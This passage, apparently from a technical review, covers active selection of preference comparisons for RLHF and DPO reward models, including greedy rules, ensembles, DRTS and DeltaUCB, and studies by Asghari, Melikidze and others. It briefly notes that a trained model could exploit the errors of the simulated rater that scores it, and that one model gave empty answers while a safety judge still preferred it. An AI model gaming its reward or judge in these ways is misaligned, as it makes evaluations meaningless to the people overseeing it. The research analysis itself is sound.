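Zhao and Jun prove that the greedy rule has an advantage on one example. Each of $d$ pairs has its own feature, and all gaps are 1 except one, which is $\epsilon < 1/4$. A rule based on width spreads its questions almost evenly and needs on the order of $d/\epsilon^2$ labels, while the greedy rule needs on the order of $d + 1/\epsilon^2$. For $d = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.05$, that is 40,000 labels compared with 500, ignoring constants and logarithms.

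Whether the remaining questions are worth asking depends on the goal. Finding the better of two responses takes roughly 10,000 times as many answers when their rewards differ by 0.01 as when they differ by 1, yet choosing the worse response in the closer pair loses only 0.01 in reward. Zhao and Jun reply that a reward model should rank all responses, including the second and third best.

The greedy rule was tested on Anthropic's dialogue data, with labels collected in batches of 50. Only a linear reward was trained, using features from a fixed 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. Over 50 runs, rewards trained on the rule's selections ranked held-out pairs more accurately than those trained with five alternatives, including random selection, APO and D-optimal design. D-optimal design did well early but then improved little. Picking the pairs with the smallest estimated gap started slowly and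 nearly caught up.

Zhao and Jun also tested whether better rankings lead to better responses. For each of 1,000 new prompts, another model wrote eight responses, and each trained reward model picked one. Two larger reward models scored the picks. To calculate the improvement over an alternative, Zhao and Jun divided their greedy rule's lead over that alternative by the alternative's lead over picking a response at random. If a random response scores 0, the alternative's pick scores 1.0 and the greedy rule's pick scores 1.1, the improvement is 10%.

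The greedy rule beat random selection and the other four alternatives on this measure, at all three label budgets and with both judges. Its lead over D-optimal design was among the smaller ones, and some confidence intervals included zero. The test supports the rule for training a linear reward on fixed features, but Zhao and Jun did not train a language model on the resulting rewards, and they leave open how much a more accurate reward model improves the final policy.

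## Tests on language models

Zhao and Jun could use the theory's error bars because they trained only a linear reward on fixed features. Nobody can compute the confidence set when the learner is a large neural network. SE-POPO and ADPO don't use a confidence set, and most work that does estimate uncertainty in language models uses an ensemble instead.

### Ensembles in place of confidence sets

A language model turns a prompt and a response into a long list of numbers, the embedding in its last layer. Several small neural networks, called heads, each map this embedding to a reward. They start from different random weights and train on the same comparisons, usually with a penalty for moving far from their starting weights. The heads end up with similar predictions where the comparisons determine the reward, and keep their initial differences elsewhere. The spread of their predictions replaces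 the error bar, and picking one head at random replaces drawing a reward function from the posterior. Because the heads share the large network, a hundred of them need little more computation than one.

The spread of the heads can understate the uncertainty. In the earlier example, the agent had asked 24 questions about politeness and none about accuracy, which left uncertainties of 0.2 for politeness and 1 for accuracy. Suppose the heads are linear, start with a spread of 1 in each weight, and are fitted to the answers by least squares with a penalty of 1. Their final spread is correct for accuracy, at 1, but for politeness it is $1/25 = 0.04$ instead of 0.2. All heads are fitted to the same answers, so the rater's errors shift them all equally and add nothing to the spread. Bootstrapping, which PSPL uses, avoids this by giving each model a different sample of the answers.

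The spread can also be too large, because the heads' rewards can differ by a constant that has no effect on their predicted comparisons. Suppose one head assigns 1 and 0 to two responses and another assigns 3 and 2. Both predict that the first response wins 73% of the time. An agent that computes a separate error bar for each response gets $2\pm1$ and $1\pm1$, so the first response's winning probability seems to lie between 27% and 95%. The agent can avoid this problem by computing each head's winning probability first and then the spread of those probabilities.

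Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, tested their ensemble by scoring its joint predictions of several preference labels. If half the heads give a response a 90% chance of winning and the other half give it 10%, the ensemble predicts 50% for a single label, as a single model could. But the ensemble gives two labels for the same comparison an 82% chance of agreeing, while the single model gives them 50%. Their ensemble and a single reward model predicted single labels about equally well, but the ensemble was much better at joint predictions. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares common ways of estimating uncertainty in reward models and finds that the size and initialisation of the underlying model matter most.

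Dwaracherla and colleagues had also shown earlier that an ensemble can reduce the number of labels needed. They added ten heads to Gemini Nano, a small Google model, without changing the model itself. For each prompt, the model wrote 100 responses and the agent chose two for a simulated rater to compare. To measure progress, they used the learned reward to pick the best of 100 responses to each new prompt, and the simulated rater compared it with an ordinary response.

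The best rule was double Thompson sampling, which draws two heads and pairs their highest-scoring responses. It needed about a tenth as many questions to reach the level that random pairs reached with 30,000. Infomax, which picks the pair whose predicted winning probability varies most across heads, did well early but fell far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that it uses questions on responses that earlier answers have shown to be poor.

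### A tenfold saving in online training

In that experiment, the answers improved only the reward model. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) also trained the language model, a version of Google's Gemma with about nine billion parameters. One head estimates the reward used for training, and 100 further pairs of networks are used to estimate the uncertainty. Each pair consists of a prior network, which keeps its random weights, and a differential network, which learns from the answers. The sum of their outputs is one plausible reward. Because the prior networks never change, the rewards continue to differ wherever the data do not make them agree.

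For each batch of 64 prompts, training goes as follows:

1. The current model writes 16 responses to each prompt, which gives 120 possible pairs.
2. The agent picks the pair whose winning probability varies most across the 100 plausible rewards, as infomax does, and asks the rater.
3. It updates the reward estimate and then the differential networks.
4. It updates the language model on the pair it asked about and on the pair with the highest and lowest estimated rewards. It then does the same with pairs from a new batch of prompts, for which it asks no questions.

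The choice in step 2 takes the shape of the preference curve into account. If three heads estimate the gap between two responses as 4, 5 and 6, they predict winning probabilities between 98.2% and 99.8%, so the answer would hardly distinguish the heads. Estimates of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 are half as far apart, but give probabilities from 38% to 62%. In one example, a prompt asked for the sentiment of a comment about drinking water. The most informative pair was "positive" and "Neutral", and the least informative was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment."

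A reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro supplied all the labels. Its developers had trained it on human feedback, and it drew each answer at random from the Bradley–Terry probabilities. Asghari and colleagues compared four algorithms:

| Algorithm | Responses come from | Choice of pair |
|---|---|---|
| Offline RLHF | The starting model | Random |
| Periodic RLHF | A model retrained every 25,600 comparisons | Random |
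| Online RLHF | The current model | Random |
| Information-directed exploration | The current model | Largest variance across heads |

With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, information-directed exploration matched the win rate that offline RLHF reached with 200,000, a measured reduction of more than a factor of ten. However, the two algorithms differ in more than how they choose pairs. Information-directed exploration also trains online, so the responses improve as the model does, and it adds a small positive constant to each training signal, which prevents the sudden loss of performance that Asghari and colleagues saw in earlier online methods. Online RLHF has both features, so it is the right baseline for judging the selection rule. Asghari and colleagues report large gains from both online learning and exploration, and the tenfold figure combines them.

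They also predict that a million comparisons with their method would match a billion with offline RLHF, a saving of a factor of 1,000. This is an extrapolation. They fitted each algorithm's win rate after $n$ comparisons with the curve

$$w(n) = 1 - \tfrac12\Big(\frac na\Big)^{-b},$$

and extended the offline curve to 5,000 times as many comparisons as in the experiment. The two headline figures together imply that the exponent $b$ is about 2.2 times as large for their method as for offline RLHF. If the ratio were 1.8, the saving at a million comparisons would be about 230. The formula also assumes that both win rates eventually approach 100%.

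The simulated rater that supplied the labels also determined the final win rates, on 1,000 new prompts. The model could therefore raise its win rate by exploiting the simulator's errors, and this would not be detectable from the win rate. The paper leaves out details needed to reproduce the results.

### Why regret rules can produce poor training data

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) used uncertainty to build datasets for training other models. For each prompt, 30 open-weight models with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters each wrote a response. An ensemble of 20 heads estimated the rewards, and a selection rule picked two responses. Qwen 3, a language model with 235 billion parameters, scored each of the two from 1 to 5 on four qualities and preferred the one with the higher average. The heads sat on a frozen network that its developers had already trained as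 a reward model, so the label counts exclude the comparisons used in that earlier training.

Suppose four responses have these estimates:

| Response | Estimated reward | Error bar |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| B | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| C | 0 | 1.5 |
| D | −2.0 | 0.3 |

The five rules that use uncertainty then choose as follows:

- InfoMax here picks the pair with the widest range of possible winning probabilities, which is B and C.
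- Double Thompson sampling draws a reward for each response from within its error bar and takes the highest, then repeats this until it has a different second response. It compares A with B, since C and D cannot come out on top.
- MaxMinLCB picks the response with the best worst-case chance against its strongest rival, and then that rival. This also gives A and B.
- Double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS) takes the highest response in one draw and the lowest in another. It pairs D with A in 70% of cases and with B in 30%.
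- DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest gap that the error bars allow, which is B and D.

Melikidze and colleagues proposed the last two and compared them with four rules that use no reward estimates. One picks two responses at random. The UltraFeedback rule has the judge score four random responses and pairs the best with one of the others. MaxMin has the judge score all 30 and pairs the best with the worst. DeltaQwen always pairs a response from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model and counts the larger model's response as the winner, without using the judge.

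They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on each dataset of about 60,000 pairs, once as a reward model and once with DPO. They evaluated the DPO models on four tests of mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and general response quality, and the reward models on RewardBench 2, which tests how well a model ranks responses. The table gives the gains over the starting model in points out of 100.

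| Rule | Judge's score, preferred response | Judge's score, rejected response | Gain with DPO | Gain as a reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.52 | 3.56 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.75 | 3.81 | 3.6 | 28.7 |
| MaxMin | 4.93 | 1.61 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| DeltaQwen | 4.55 | 2.92 | 13.7 | 10.0 |
| InfoMax | 3.67 | 3.16 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 4.86 | 4.58 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
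| MaxMinLCB | 4.86 | 4.68 | 1.6 | 23.0 |
| DRTS | 4.75 | 1.97 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 4.71 | 2.11 | 12.0 | 33.9 |

Double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB have regret guarantees, and they did find good responses, with average scores above 4.7 compared with 4.0 for random selection. But regret measures the quality of the responses shown to the rater, and here the responses matter only as training data for another model. If both responses in a pair are excellent, DPO raises the probability of one and lowers that of the other, even though they are almost equally good. Melikidze and colleagues argue that a pair with a large difference in quality gives a clearer signal.

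This does not contradict the theory, which favours comparing similar options because upsets, where the worse option wins, reveal the size of the gap. The judge here always prefers the response with the higher score, so there are no upsets to learn from. The aim also differs from that of Dwaracherla and colleagues, whose reward model had to find the best of 100 responses from one language model. Telling good responses apart helps with that task, and double Thompson sampling performed best on it.

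DPO trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB beat DPO trained on 60,000 pairs chosen at random or by one of the three older uncertainty-based rules. The advantage in DPO also held on three other sets of prompts. The evidence is weaker for reward models. When Melikidze and colleagues repeated the selection with five random seeds, the average reward-model gain was 27.7 points for DRTS and 28.2 for DeltaUCB, about the same as the 27.8 from the table's single run with random selection. For DPO, the averages were 11.4 and 10.1, still far above random selection. They also tuned the uncertainty-based rules on the tests in the table.

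The advantage of DRTS over random selection also depends on the training loss. With SimPO, an alternative to DPO, random selection gained 16.6 points and DRTS 18.1. This 1.5-point gap is about as large as the variation between seeds with one dataset. On the full dataset, switching from DPO to SimPO improved the model more than switching from random selection to DRTS, although random selection needed many more pairs to reach that level.

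It is also unclear how much the uncertainty estimate contributes to DRTS's results. MaxMin does nearly as well in DPO without one, though it needs the judge to score all 30 responses. DeltaQwen does slightly better with no labels, but does poorly with reward models and with other losses. Melikidze and colleagues did not test a rule that pairs the responses with the highest and lowest estimated rewards and ignores uncertainty. Such a test would show whether DRTS benefits from exploration or only from the large reward gap between the paired responses.

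### Random selection in online DPO

*Random Is Hard to Beat* tests selection when both responses come from the model being trained, using four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. Both selection methods started from the same fine-tuned model and had the same prompts, the same number of labels and 625 training steps. The paper averages each result over three seeds. The judges that supplied the labels ranged from DeBERTa, a weak reward model, to GPT-5.

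The active method selects prompts by entropy, then selects the response pairs with the largest estimated gap in reward, without using an ensemble. *CoAct* (2026) traces this family of rules to 2024 work by Muldrew and colleagues, and explains the two stages on the grounds that prompts with high entropy are more likely to produce uncertain preferences. Entropy is a rough guide to this uncertainty, since a request for a poem has high entropy because many poems are possible, even if the model has already learned which ones the rater likes. The second stage favours pairs for which the model's estimate is most decisive, whereas ADPO queries the pairs with the smallest estimated gaps.

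Across the study's 27 reported combinations of task, judge and model, random selection had the higher average win rate against the starting model in 17, and active selection in 10. With judges from the GPT-5 family, random selection was ahead in all six combinations. On one set of general instructions, for example, GPT-5 preferred the trained 7-billion-parameter model to the starting model 54.7% of the time after random selection and 49.0% after active selection. Active selection also took about 20 times as long per training cycle, because the agent had to generate and score many extra responses.

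Active selection sometimes prevented a collapse in accuracy. When the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma learned to avoid harmful answers from DeBERTa's labels, its accuracy on seven standard tests fell by an average of 12.4 points with random selection and 0.4 with active selection. But when a 3-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on general instructions with DeBERTa's labels, it lost an average of 9.4 points with active selection and gained 1.1 with random selection. In both cases, results differed widely between the three seeds.

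High win rates can hide such failures. In one run with Beaver, a reward model trained to judge safety, Gemma gave shorter and shorter answers until it returned an empty response to all 16 sampled prompts. The judge still preferred the trained model to the starting model more than 70% of the time.

### What could explain the different results

| | Asghari and colleagues | Melikidze and colleagues | *Random Is Hard to Beat* |
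|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate responses | 16 from the current model | One from each of 30 models | Several from the current model |
| Basis for selection | 100 pairs of networks | 20 heads on a frozen reward model | Entropy and estimated reward gap |
| Source of labels | Simulated rater with random errors | Language model that scores each response | Reward models and GPT-5 models |
| Comparisons | Up to 200,000 | About 60,000 in the main test | 10,000 |
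| Use of the labels | Reward model, which then trains the policy | DPO or a separate reward model | DPO |
| Measure | Win rate by the same simulator | Four tests and RewardBench 2 | Win rate by a judge and seven tests |
| Main baseline | Offline RLHF | Random and fixed rules | Random selection in online DPO |

Part of the disagreement comes from the baselines. The tenfold saving is relative to offline RLHF, while in *Random Is Hard to Beat* the random method also trains online. Budget size is a less likely explanation, since DRTS was already far ahead of random selection with 10,000 pairs.

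The candidate pool probably matters for rules that favour large gaps. When Melikidze and colleagues restricted the pool to the 15 largest models, the gain from DRTS fell from 11.2 points to 1.7. With only the five largest and five smallest models, it was 9.0. Responses from a single model are likely to differ less in quality than responses from models of very different sizes, so the active method in *Random Is Hard to Beat* may have had little variation to choose from. But Melikidze and colleagues did not test random selection on the restricted pools, so we can't tell how much of DRTS's advantage remains there. Asghari and colleagues report a benefit from exploration with candidates from a single model, so a varied pool cannot be the whole explanation.

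The choice of uncertainty estimate may also matter. The spread of an ensemble is meant to measure how much the answers so far have revealed about the reward, which entropy and the estimated reward gap do not measure. But an ensemble alone is not enough, because InfoMax used one and did worse than random selection in DPO.

How the labels are used could explain why a similar rule worked for Asghari and colleagues. In DPO, the policy learns from the same pair that the rater judges, so that pair has to be both informative and a good example. Asghari and colleagues partly separate these roles. They query the rater on the most uncertain pair and use the answer to improve a reward model. They then train the policy on pairs with high and low estimated rewards, which resemble the pairs DRTS selects. They also found that online methods without a reward model were not competitive in their setting.

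None of the three studies tests these explanations separately. One could do so by adding an ensemble to the online DPO experiments, with the same models, judges and candidates, and then repeating the comparison with a separate reward model. Larger models are also untested, and *Random Is Hard to Beat* leaves open whether its result holds at 70 billion parameters or more. Automatic judges supplied the labels in all three studies, so the savings could differ with human raters.
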